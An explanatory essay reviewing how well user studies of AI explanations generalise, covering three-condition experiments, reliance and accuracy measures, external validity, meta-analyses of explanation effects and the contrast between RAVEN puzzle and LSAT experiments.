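# How far user studies of AI explanations generalise: tasks, expertise, realism and study size

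## What user studies of AI explanations measure, and what generalising from them means

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that builds and tests methods for explaining what AI systems do. An explanation here is information shown to a person about why a system gave a particular output, such as why a lender's model rejected an application or a diagnostic model flagged a chest X-ray. Lenders have legal as well as practical reasons to provide explanations. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) cites US adverse-action rules as an example of regulation that requires them for certain decisions.

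Researchers test explanation methods in user studies, which are experiments or interview studies in which people use or judge explanations. In the usual experiment, participants make a series of decisions with AI advice, but only some participants see explanations, and the researchers compare the groups. A bank reading the result, for example, wants to know what would happen with its own credit officers. How much it can learn depends on what the researchers measured and on how much the study's participants and task differ from the bank's officers and their work.

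### One loan decision, four explanations

The user study in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) includes a fictional loan applicant called Cora. She is 57, has one existing loan and asks for $14,318 over 36 months, and the bank turns her down. A credit officer looking at her file might see any of the following (with invented wording and numbers):

- A feature attribution scores how much each input feature pushed the output. Cora's might read: duration −0.30, amount −0.15, age −0.10, existing loans +0.05. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for producing such scores. The equivalent for an X-ray is a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that weighed most.
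- A similar example is a past case that the model treated the same way. An applicant aged 55 wanted $13,900 over 36 months, and the model rejected that application too.
- A counterfactual gives a small change to the input that would have flipped the output. With a duration of 18 months, the model would have approved Cora's loan.
- A written rationale from a language model puts reasons into prose: the long repayment period and the size of the loan make this a risky application, and a single existing loan does little to offset that.

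Written rationales come about in two ways. In the loan example of *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a separate model assesses the application, SHAP scores its features, and GPT-4 turns the scores into a paragraph, adding domain knowledge such as financial thresholds. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, one fine-tuned language model produces the mortgage decision and the reasons for it together. Readers can check the loan paragraph against the SHAP scores, but the mortgage rationale comes with no separate scores.

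Cora wants an explanation of her rejection so she knows what she could change, while the credit officer wants one to help decide whether to overrule the model. Some studies ask participants to judge what would be useful to the customer, and others give them the officer's role. An explanation that works well for one audience could easily work badly for the other.

It is less obvious than it looks that an explanation should improve the officer's decision at all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as a function of two things, the features that went into the model and the prediction that came out. They then consider an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the whole file and the prediction, knows exactly how these relate to the true state of affairs (here, whether the applicant will repay), and always picks the action with the highest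 expected payoff. Writing R for that expected payoff, they prove that

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction).

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal loan officer, because it contains no information about repayment that the features and the prediction did not already contain. Real officers overlook things in the file, weigh them badly, or don't know how the model behaves, and an explanation can help with any of these problems or make them worse. Since the explanation helps only where officers fall short of the ideal, its benefit should depend on how they fall short. A trainee and an officer with twenty years in lending presumably miss different things, so even before looking at any data, there is reason to expect the effects of explanations to generalise poorly from one group of people to another.

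### The three conditions of the standard experiment

In the full version of the experiment, one group sees only the case, a second also sees the AI's prediction, and a third sees the case, the prediction and an explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used this design with 288 people, who each accepted or rejected eight loan requests online. They had one condition with no AI, one with AI but no explanation, and one for each of four explanation styles (example-based, feature-based, rule-based and counterfactual).

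Suppose unaided participants get 64% of loan decisions right, those given only an AI prediction get 72%, and those given a prediction and an explanation get 73%. The added effect of the explanation is performance with both minus performance with the prediction alone, here 1 point. Comparing the last group with unaided participants gives a gain of 9 points, but 8 of those came with the prediction alone. A comparison with unaided participants can't isolate the explanation's effect, because the prediction and the explanation are introduced together. Confusing the two effects is a real risk because predictions alone often help quite a lot. Cau and Spano cite a 2020 nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants who saw AI predictions, with or without explanations, answered more accurately than participants who had no AI.

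The unaided condition still earns its place. It shows whether the advice helped in the first place, and how much people already knew.

Even the right comparison, against an "AI-only" condition, needs care, partly because "AI-only" can mean different things. In Cau and Spano's loan interface, the AI information included the model's confidence and accuracy as well as its prediction. An explanation probably adds less to all of that than to a bare "reject", so two studies can report different effects of adding an explanation because their baselines differ.

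Another issue arises when the same people go through the conditions in sequence. In a 2023 radiology study, *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists looked for a collapsed lung in 160 chest X-rays, first with the model's prediction and then with a saliency map added. This does compare AI-only with AI-plus-explanation, but the second judgement is also a second look at the image, and a second look might change some answers by itself. The researchers mixed in ten maps of random noise, which offers a partial check: if answers shift just as much after a meaningless map, the real maps deserve little credit. (Ten is not many.)

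Guo and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment in which participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words according to LIME raised accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so it is unclear how much of the LIME gain came from the content of the explanation and how much from having any words highlighted. Without a control such as random highlighting, a study can measure the effect of displaying an explanation, but not how much of that effect comes from its content.

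### What researchers measure

Decision accuracy, the most direct outcome, is the share of loan applications that participants judge correctly, according to what happened to the loans or what the dataset records. It reflects both how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice, which researchers often measure separately. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

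For a yes-or-no decision the relation is simple. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and participants follow right advice at rate a and wrong advice at rate b, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

If an AI is right 80% of the time, and participants follow 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, their accuracy is 80%. A persuasive explanation that raises those rates to 95% and 75% increases accuracy to 81%, so a study would report a small benefit even though participants had become much worse at catching errors. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same change in behaviour would reduce accuracy from 70% to 67%. The change improves accuracy only when the AI is right more than 75% of the time. An accuracy result therefore depends on how often the AI erred on the cases the researchers chose, and a reader who has only the accuracy figure can't tell whether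 the result would hold for a different set of cases.

Some studies test whether people can predict a model's output, correct or not, from an application and an explanation. This is a proxy task, meaning that it stands in for the real decision. Other studies ask people how much they trust the system, how well they understand it, or which explanation they prefer. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, participants read two pieces of feedback on Cora's loan rejection. One said that the bank would have rejected her even if she had asked for only $1,397. The other said the same and added "because your Age is 57". Participants then chose the one more useful to the customer. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* reports that underwriters and prospective consumers both preferred a tuned model's rationales to an untuned model's on clarity, trust and other dimensions. Neither comparison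 shows whether anyone made a better lending decision.

A claim that an explanation "works" is incomplete without the outcome measured, because an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) ran a loan experiment with 306 participants, who first decided alone and could then revise their decision after seeing AI advice and explanations. Participants who could question the system in a conversation had somewhat better understanding and higher trust than those who used a dashboard of explanations. Both groups over-relied on the AI, and a version of the conversation that ran on a large language model made this worse. Cau and Spano found nearly the reverse pattern, in which participants rated counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations but did better with them. The accuracy gain is the less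 certain part of that result, since they state it without qualification in their abstract but more cautiously in their list of contributions ("potentially improving overall accuracy").

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use, and much of the field still uses their terms.

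Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features in an explanation, and shows that a new method scores better on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated that kind of model or property.

Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. The participants can be lay people, which makes the study cheaper and larger. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples of tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation, and saying what would have to change in the input to get a different output. The question about Cora's feedback is an example of the first task.

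Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the real users, task and data of its intended use, such as credit officers deciding on actual applications or radiologists reading films in their normal work. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count studies in which domain experts do a shorter or partial version of the task. The 2023 pneumothorax study fits that looser description, since its radiologists looked for one condition in images from a public dataset. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a comparison that the three-condition experiment lacks, which is how much explanations written by people help others with the same task.

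Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the links between levels as open problems, including which features of a real task a simplified one has to preserve. They did not claim that success at one level implies success at the next. To investigate these links, they proposed a large table with real-world tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Statistical methods could then identify the properties that make tasks alike. The obstacle they noted is that every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

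### External validity and its four dimensions

External validity is the extent to which a study's conclusion holds for other people, tasks, settings and times, whereas internal validity concerns whether the conclusion is right about the study itself. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced both terms in 1957. The usual modern treatment is *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), which builds on the work of Lee Cronbach. Cronbach described an experiment by its units (usually people), treatments, observations (the outcomes) and settings. He wrote utos for the instances that a study sampled and UTOS for the wider domain that the researcher is asking about. He put an asterisk in front of UTOS to refer to people, treatments, outcomes and settings that nobody in the study observed directly.

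A bank reading Cau and Spano's experiment is nearly always asking about the last of these:

| Dimension | In the experiment | What a bank might ask about |
|---|---|---|
| People | 288 participants in an online study | Its own credit officers |
| Treatments | Four styles of explanation, shown with AI information | The one style built into its software, on its own model |
| Outcomes | Accuracy, reliance, cognitive load | Defaults, and good customers turned away |
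| Settings | Eight loan requests on a web page | A working week of applications, with deadlines and colleagues |

A difference in any one row can change the result. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021), a review for political scientists, adds time and mechanisms to the list. Time matters a lot when the treatment is a rationale written by a language model, because the model may be out of service by the time anyone reads the study. The question about mechanisms is whether the effect would come about in the same way elsewhere. If a counterfactual helps online participants by teaching them how lending works, it will do little for people who already know this.

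Findley and colleagues distinguish between generalisability, which concerns the population a sample came from, and transportability, which concerns a population it did not come from. Researchers tend to conflate the two. If a researcher recruits 300 people from an online platform, applying the findings to the platform's other users is generalising, while applying them to mortgage underwriters is transporting. Recruiting 3,000 people from the same platform would strengthen the inference about its users but not the one about underwriters.

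Random assignment doesn't solve either problem. It makes the groups within a study comparable, so that a difference between them reflects the explanation. Selecting participants at random from a defined population is a separate step, which experimenters seldom take. Shadish and colleagues observe that random selection of treatments, outcomes and settings is even rarer. They say that scientists mostly generalise by reasoning from the resemblance between the study and the target, from differences they consider irrelevant, and from theories about why the effect occurs. This can be sensible, but the conclusion depends on judging correctly which differences matter.

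Discussions of realism often use the term "ecological validity". The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue that a person can perceive and what the person wants to know. In lending, the ecological validity of a clean credit history would be how strongly it correlates with repayment. The term did not originally refer to whether an experiment feels realistic. For experiments, Brunswik proposed "representative design", in which researchers sample the situations in a study as carefully as they sample the people, from the range of situations to which they want to generalise. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, recounts Brunswik's complaint of a "double standard" in psychology, where researchers would recruit hundreds of participants to judge one or two other people and then draw conclusions about how well humans judge each other. A milder version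 of this complaint applies to a study that shows eight loan applications to 288 participants.

Later psychologists merged the two ideas, and "ecologically valid" came to mean roughly "like the real world". In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) found that researchers applied the newer meaning to stimuli, tasks, settings, data and theories, usually without defining it. They recommend that researchers stop appealing to the real world and name the specific context they care about. That seems right for AI explanations, because researchers could then test whether a result holds for, say, credit officers who decide forty applications a day with a particular model.

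### A worked example of transport

Suppose a study finds that an explanation raises the accuracy of novices by 6 points over the AI-only condition and lowers that of specialists by 2. (Who should count as a specialist is itself in dispute.) Novices make up 90% of the sample, so the average added effect in the study is

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) = +5.2 points.

Now take a workplace where novices make up 10% of the staff:

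0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.2 points.

The study is internally sound and its main finding is correct for its participants, but the workplace would do slightly worse with the explanation than without it. The average effect is positive when novices make up more than a quarter of the group and negative when they make up less. Expertise is a moderator here, meaning a variable that the size or direction of an effect depends on. If the explanation had helped novices and experts by the same amount, the mix would not matter. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) similarly says that most worries about external validity come down to effects that differ from one unit to another.

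Findley and colleagues express the difference a researcher observes between two groups as the effect in the target population plus four biases. Two of these concern internal validity, and random assignment usually removes them. The other two come from an unrepresentative sample and from treatments or outcomes that differ from the ones of interest. In the example, the sample bias is 5.2 − (−1.2) = 6.4 points, which is larger than the effect the study reported. Recruiting more participants in the same proportions would make the estimate of 5.2 more precise but would not reduce the sample bias.

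Reweighting the groups, as above, removes this bias only under certain conditions. *From Local to Global* (2019), which studies how well the results of a natural experiment on fertility carry over between countries, states two that apply here. The first is overlap, which means that every kind of person in the target has to appear in the study. A study with no specialists cannot produce the −2, so its readers could not tell that the sign changes. Including only a few specialists helps little. If the study had 300 participants, split evenly between the AI-only and explanation conditions, each condition would have only 15 specialists. If individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval around the −2 would run from roughly −9 to +5. The forecast for the workplace would then depend almost entirely on the study's least precise estimate.

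The other condition is that the effect within each group is the same at the bank as in the study. Reweighting does not guarantee this. A novice in an online study may never have read a loan file, whereas a novice at the bank is a trainee officer with some training, a manager nearby and a reason to worry about defaults. The 6-point effect may hold only for the first kind of novice. Any other difference that alters how people use the explanation, such as a less accurate model or less time per application, can also change the effect. Researchers can measure some of these differences and subdivide the groups by them before reweighting, but each subdivision leaves fewer people per group, and there were already only 15 specialists per condition.

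## How much the effect of explanations varies between studies

A single experiment usually has one pool of participants and one or two tasks, so it can't show how much its result would change with other people or another task. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments, can at least measure how much those results differ. The largest meta-analysis of the added effect of explanations is Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026).

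### Putting experiments on one scale

Five percentage points of accuracy may be a lot on one task and little on another. Meta-analysts therefore usually convert each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In the 2020 nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who saw explanations judged 74% of meals correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's predictions. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the standardised difference is 6/12, or 0.50. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

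The conversion makes an effect look larger when participants' scores lie close together. In van der Waa and colleagues' 2021 experiment on insulin doses, one type of explanation raised accuracy by 8 points, only slightly more than 6, but the standardised difference was 1.36 because the scores lay much closer together. The spread depends partly on the design, since a score based on few cases is noisier than one based on many. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) note in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that some experiments scored people on as few as 15 images and others on as many as 500. Some of the variation in standardised effects will therefore come from the measurement rather than the explanations.

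The next step is to average the effects. A fixed-effect model assumes that all the studies estimate one true effect and that their results differ only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that each study has its own true effect, and it estimates the average of these effects and their variance, τ² (tau squared), which is the heterogeneity. Each result is weighted by 1/(v + τ²), where v is its sampling variance. With no heterogeneity, a comparison of 400 people would count ten times as much as a comparison of 40. With a τ² of 0.035, it counts only about three times as much, because even a very precise study measures just one of many true effects.

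Researchers most often report heterogeneity as I², the percentage of the variation between results that sampling error does not account for. It comes from a statistic called Q, which adds up the squared distances of the results from their average, each scaled by its sampling error. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would be about one less than the number of results. Haag's main analysis has 68 comparisons and a Q of 133.5, so

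I² = (133.5 − 67) / 133.5 = 50%.

I² estimates the share of the variation in study results that comes from differences in the true effects rather than from sampling error. It does not measure how large those differences are. A pool of very large studies could have an I² of 95% even if the true effects hardly differed, because there would be so little sampling error.

### What the 2026 meta-analysis found

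Haag included 33 studies from 27 reports. All of them used classification tasks with right and wrong answers, such as whether a mushroom is edible, whether a hotel review is fake, whether a defendant will reoffend and which strawberries are rotten. He left out experiments in which the same people went through several conditions or participants guessed what the model would predict. He also excluded 82 reports because they lacked a suitable control group.

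Participants given AI predictions and explanations outperformed unaided participants by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, I² 86%, about 4,589 participants). They outperformed participants given only AI predictions by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16, I² 50%, about 7,706 participants). If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, these gains are about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the improvement over unaided work therefore seems to come from the predictions.

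Even the 1 point may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials, which covers, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. The added effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk, and the differences were statistically significant (p = 0.02). The 0.11 is uncertain because Haag reports it as significant, but its interval (−0.04 to 0.25) includes zero. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15).

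The steady rise with risk of bias also did not appear in an earlier version with 16 studies, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), where the three figures were 0.07, −0.02 and 0.38. The high-risk studies had the largest effect in both versions, so that finding is more believable than the steady rise. However, bias does not explain why results differ between studies, since I² was 50% with the high-risk studies and 53% without them.

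The type of explanation did not account for the variation between studies either. The added effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.49). Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, which is a little stronger than the data support, since the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21. But these results give no basis for ranking the types, and the 2024 version had the opposite order, with counterfactuals at 0.17 and feature attributions at 0.06.

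### A rough prediction interval

The confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16 describes uncertainty about the average. A bank that is considering explanations for its credit officers needs a forecast for one new setting, and for this the relevant range is the prediction interval, in which the true effect of a new, comparable study is expected to fall. Its formula is

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is about 2 for a 95% interval. More studies shrink SE towards zero but leave τ² where it is, so a prediction interval can stay wide however much evidence accumulates.

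A rough interval follows from Haag's published figures:

- With 7,706 participants in 68 comparisons, the average comparison has about 113 people.
- For two equal groups and a small effect, the sampling variance is about 4 divided by the number of people, so 4/113 ≈ 0.035.
- An I² of 50% means that heterogeneity accounts for as much variance as sampling error does, so τ² is also about 0.035. The true effects then have a standard deviation of about 0.19.
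- The standard error of the average is about 0.038, so the interval is 0.09 ± 2 × √(0.035 + 0.0014), or about −0.29 to 0.47.

With a standard deviation of 10 points for individual accuracy, explanations in a new study could lower accuracy by up to 3 points or raise it by up to almost 5. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about a third of them are negative.

This is a rough estimate, but the method can be checked against a published result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gives a properly calculated prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74 for a smaller pool. Applying the same shortcut to its summary figures gives −0.54 to 0.68, which is close but slightly too narrow. The interval for Haag's data is probably too narrow as well. The shortcut assumes groups of equal size, but Haag split a control group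 when several explanation conditions shared it, and unequal groups have more sampling variance. Also, the 68 comparisons come from at most 33 studies, so many share a task, an AI model and a pool of participants, and their results are probably more alike than those of 68 separate studies would be.

### Five influential comparisons

The prediction interval is arguably too wide. Haag identified five comparisons unusually far from the average. Without them, the average is 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) and I² drops from 50% to 15%. By the same calculation, τ² is only about 0.006 and the prediction interval is about −0.07 to 0.27, or from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3. Only about one true effect in eight would be negative. On this reading, explanations help slightly almost everywhere, and the five outliers make their effects look inconsistent.

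Removing the most extreme results from any pool lowers its heterogeneity, and Haag chose these five because they were extreme. With 68 comparisons, about three would lie that far out even if the random-effects model were exactly right. Haag suggests that the five reflect contextual differences between studies. If so, they are evidence about how much context matters, and there is less reason to exclude them than if they came from coding errors or broken experiments.

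Haag seems undecided about how to interpret the variability. In his results, he attributes most of it to a few conditions, but in his discussion he calls the effect of explanations "highly contingent" and describes the pool as a mixture of very diverse results. The wider interval seems like the better default for someone who doesn't know how their setting compares with the studies, because their setting could be one of the exceptions. The narrower interval is reasonable for someone with grounds to think their setting is typical of the pool. Both intervals include zero, and neither includes large benefits in an ordinary case.

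### The 2022 and 2024 meta-analyses

Schemmer and colleagues were the first to try pooling these experiments. They found 393 articles and could use nine. They report 44 "studies" because they counted each experimental condition as one. The average added effect of explanations, from 11 conditions and 999 observations, was 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30, I² 57%).

The largest of the 11 effects, 1.36, came from the insulin experiment, which compared 15 people with 8 after the control group was divided. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) tested the same kind of explanation, a decision rule, on two tasks. The effect was −0.55, the most negative of the 11, when people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and +0.28 when they predicted people's income. The two effects differ by more than chance would explain, even though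 the researchers and the explanation method were the same.

Schemmer and colleagues' average is very close to Haag's, but the two analyses define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score ("the model is 80% sure") as an explanation, and the most heavily weighted comparison in their pool tested only confidence scores. Haag put predictions with a confidence score in the AI-only condition. Their agreement on a small average is therefore weaker corroboration than it looks, especially because the pools overlap.

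Vaccaro and colleagues asked a broader question: whether people and AI together do better than either alone. They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Later authors sometimes confuse these counts. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalyses the same data, refers to "all 74 studies". On average, the combinations did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high.

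| Analysis | Comparison | Average effect | I² | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI with explanation against AI-only | 0.09 | 50% | −0.29 to 0.47 (rough) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanation against AI-only | 0.07 | 57% | −0.59 to 0.74 |
| Haag | AI with explanation against unaided people | 0.52 | 86% | −0.4 to 1.5 (rough) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanation against unaided people | 0.59 | 85% | −0.54 to 1.71 |
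| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against unaided people | 0.64 | 94% | −0.6 to 1.9 (rough) |

The overall effect of AI assistance varies much more between studies than the added effect of the explanation does. This makes sense because the value of the prediction depends on how much better the AI is than the person, which differs greatly between tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the gain over unaided people had an effect size of 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without, a difference that was not significant. They suggest that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations and more on the kind of task and the relative strengths of people and AI. But this comparison is a weak test of explanations, because the results with and without them come from different experiments. If the two groups are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about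 −0.20 to 0.14, which includes Haag's 0.09. Haag compared conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of an explanation much better.

### From a small average to "explanations do not help"

With an average effect of 0.09, explanations do not seem to produce large and dependable gains in accuracy. Even with the wider prediction interval, only one or two new studies in a hundred would have a true effect above 0.5. Anyone who expects explanations to greatly improve their staff's accuracy needs a specific reason to think so.

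An average effect of 0.09 can come from a uniform small benefit or from benefits in some settings and harm in others, as in the earlier example of novices who gained 6 points and specialists who lost 2, so it can't be assumed to hold in every setting. Some individual experiments show clear gains. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts who inspected images of electronic products identified defective ones more precisely with explanations than with predictions alone, and the explanations did not slow them down. But a pool of this size would contain some successes by luck, so one positive experiment shows only that a benefit is possible.

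Explanations can also change behaviour a lot while barely changing accuracy, as in the earlier example of the persuasive explanation. Among their nine articles, Schemmer and colleagues found several in which explanations made people more willing to accept advice, but only one, the nutrition experiment, in which people became better at telling good advice from bad. Such changes in behaviour matter to an employer who worries about rare and expensive errors, even if average accuracy stays the same.

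A small benefit can be worth having. If explanations lead to one extra correct decision per hundred, a team that makes 10,000 decisions a year will get 100 more right, with little downside if the explanations take no time to read. But the effect is negative in a third of settings, and the team's might be one of them.

### What pooling can show about tasks and participants

Pooling studies can show that results vary by more than chance and roughly by how much. It is much worse at showing why, because the studies were not randomly assigned to tasks. In Haag's pool, explanations helped in all three studies that had people judge mushrooms. The task could explain this, but the three studies come from overlapping research teams, and the gains may owe as much to how these researchers design their explanations and interfaces.

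The same problem affects the most striking task difference in Schemmer and colleagues' results. People with AI and explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.72 on text but by only 0.01 on tables of data. The text results come from four articles, one of which supplied 14 of the 23 conditions, and the table results come from two. The difference might also have nothing to do with explanations, since the comparison is with unaided people and the AI itself could have been more useful on the text tasks.

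Vaccaro and colleagues describe a cleaner case. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and reached 90% with the AI. Here the task is the main thing that changed, so it is much easier to blame the task for the difference. (One proposed reason for such differences is that tasks vary in how much useful information the assistance adds to what people already see.)

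Knowing the broad type of task doesn't help much in predicting the effect either. Haag's appendix covers four reports on loans or credit, and their results differ. Bauer and colleagues (2023) found that feature attributions sometimes led people to over-rely on wrong predictions and so lowered their performance. Jakubik and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found a general improvement, and Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the effect on accuracy depended on the explanation method. A bank reading these reports would learn that it can't assume a benefit, but couldn't tell which of the four results to expect.

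Pooling studies is even less informative about differences between participants. Schemmer and colleagues had only online samples, so their data could not show whether professionals respond differently. Haag wanted to test whether the effect depends on people's knowledge of AI and on the accuracy of the AI's predictions, but most studies did not report the relevant measures or were too similar to one another. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experts with non-experts and found almost the same gain over unaided work, 0.67 and 0.63, but these figures are for AI assistance as a whole. Testing whether explanations help experts less than novices would require estimating how the added effect of explanations changes with expertise, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they have too few studies to detect interactions of this kind.

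When studies of doctors use X-rays and studies of online workers use hotel reviews, comparing them does not separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task. More studies of the same kind would not solve this problem. Experiments that gave both groups the same task would help, particularly if researchers shared the data for each participant so that others could pool individual results instead of averages.

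The prediction interval is also limited to new studies comparable to those in Haag's pool. All 27 reports date from 2020 to 2024, and he included only feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. The pool does not cover, for example, a credit officer who reads a rationale from a 2026 language model and can ask it follow-up questions.

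## Why the same kind of explanation helps on one task and not on another

Researchers often conclude that the effect of an explanation depends on the task. Two experiments with clearly different results are enough to show that the effect differs between tasks, but the conclusion also requires that the tasks themselves cause the difference. That is much harder to show, because researchers who move to a new task usually change the AI model, the wording of the explanations and the set of cases as well.

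The second premise matters more to anyone applying the results. If something about lending makes explanations useful, a bank should look at other studies of lending. If the difference came from the AI model or from how well the explanations were written, a study of an unrelated task with a similar system could be a better guide.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of AI support on two tasks. In one experiment, people solved RAVEN matrices, which are grids of abstract shapes where the solver has to work out the pattern and pick the missing panel from eight candidates. In the other, people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, each with four possible answers. Each condition had 20 university students with STEM backgrounds, who each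 did ten items chosen to be fairly hard. The AI was right on six of the ten in every condition.

On the puzzles, people without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Some of these groups also saw a language model's explanation, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option, but none did significantly better than the group that saw only the prediction. On the LSAT questions, people who saw only the prediction got 48.5% right, while those who also read a language model's explanations got 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%.

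Cohen and colleagues also measured how often people followed correct advice, and how often they found the right answer when the advice was wrong:

| Task and support | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN, language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| RAVEN, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
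| LSAT, language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Accuracy is 0.6 times the first rate plus 0.4 times the second. With more than two options, a participant who rejects wrong advice must still find the right answer. On the LSAT, the language-model explanations improved both rates, so they did more than make people accept the AI's advice. But people who saw these explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

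The score of the prediction-only group on RAVEN lay somewhere between 53.5% and 60.5%, so the added effect of the language-model explanations there was between −3.5 and +3.5 points. On the LSAT it was +24 points. Cohen and colleagues did not test whether these two effects differ from each other, but a rough calculation suggests that they do. With ten items per person, chance alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 16 points. The difference between two groups of 20 then has a standard error of about 5 points, and a comparison of two such differences has one of about 7. The gap is at least 20.5 points, or nearly three standard errors. So the first premise seems to hold for these two experiments, at least for the items that the researchers picked. (They report an identical test statistic for accuracy and for error correction on the LSAT, so one of the two is probably a copying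 mistake.)

They also found no benefit on RAVEN in a smaller study, in which 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the prediction, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 49.8% after the prediction, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the prediction but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation, even though accuracy did not improve.

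### What else changed between the two experiments

The explanations differed as well as the task. On RAVEN, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them, and the prompt asked for three or four lines on the logic behind the best choice. The model had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to the prompt. On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations, and the prompt asked for a sentence or two on every answer option and how it related to the argument. LSAT participants could therefore still read something about the right answer when the AI picked a wrong one, while RAVEN participants could not.

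The puzzles also differed between RAVEN conditions, because the researchers needed six that the model used in each condition got right and four that it got wrong. The heatmaps and probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network specialised in these puzzles. The choice of puzzles may therefore have caused or hidden some differences between RAVEN conditions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

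The difference between Claude's explanations and ChatGPT-5's could account for much of the contrast between the puzzles and the LSAT questions. On the LSAT questions, the group that read explanations by human experts got 55.5% right, 17 percentage points less than the group that read ChatGPT-5's. Both groups had the same task and the same source of predictions, so the explanations may have caused the gap.

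The expert explanations came from an earlier LSAT experiment, which Bansal, Wu and colleagues described in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). About 100 people per condition answered 20 questions with help from RoBERTa, an older language model. RoBERTa got 65% of the questions right, close to the 67% that people got on their own in a pilot study. The explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy (p = 0.64). They tended to raise it when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

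One difference is that Bansal and colleagues' comparison group saw the model's confidence as well as its prediction, which is a stronger baseline than the prediction alone. This probably doesn't explain much, because Cohen and colleagues had a similar condition in which people saw probabilities, and that group got only 47.0% right. (ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, though, so its probabilities may have been worth less than RoBERTa's confidence scores.)

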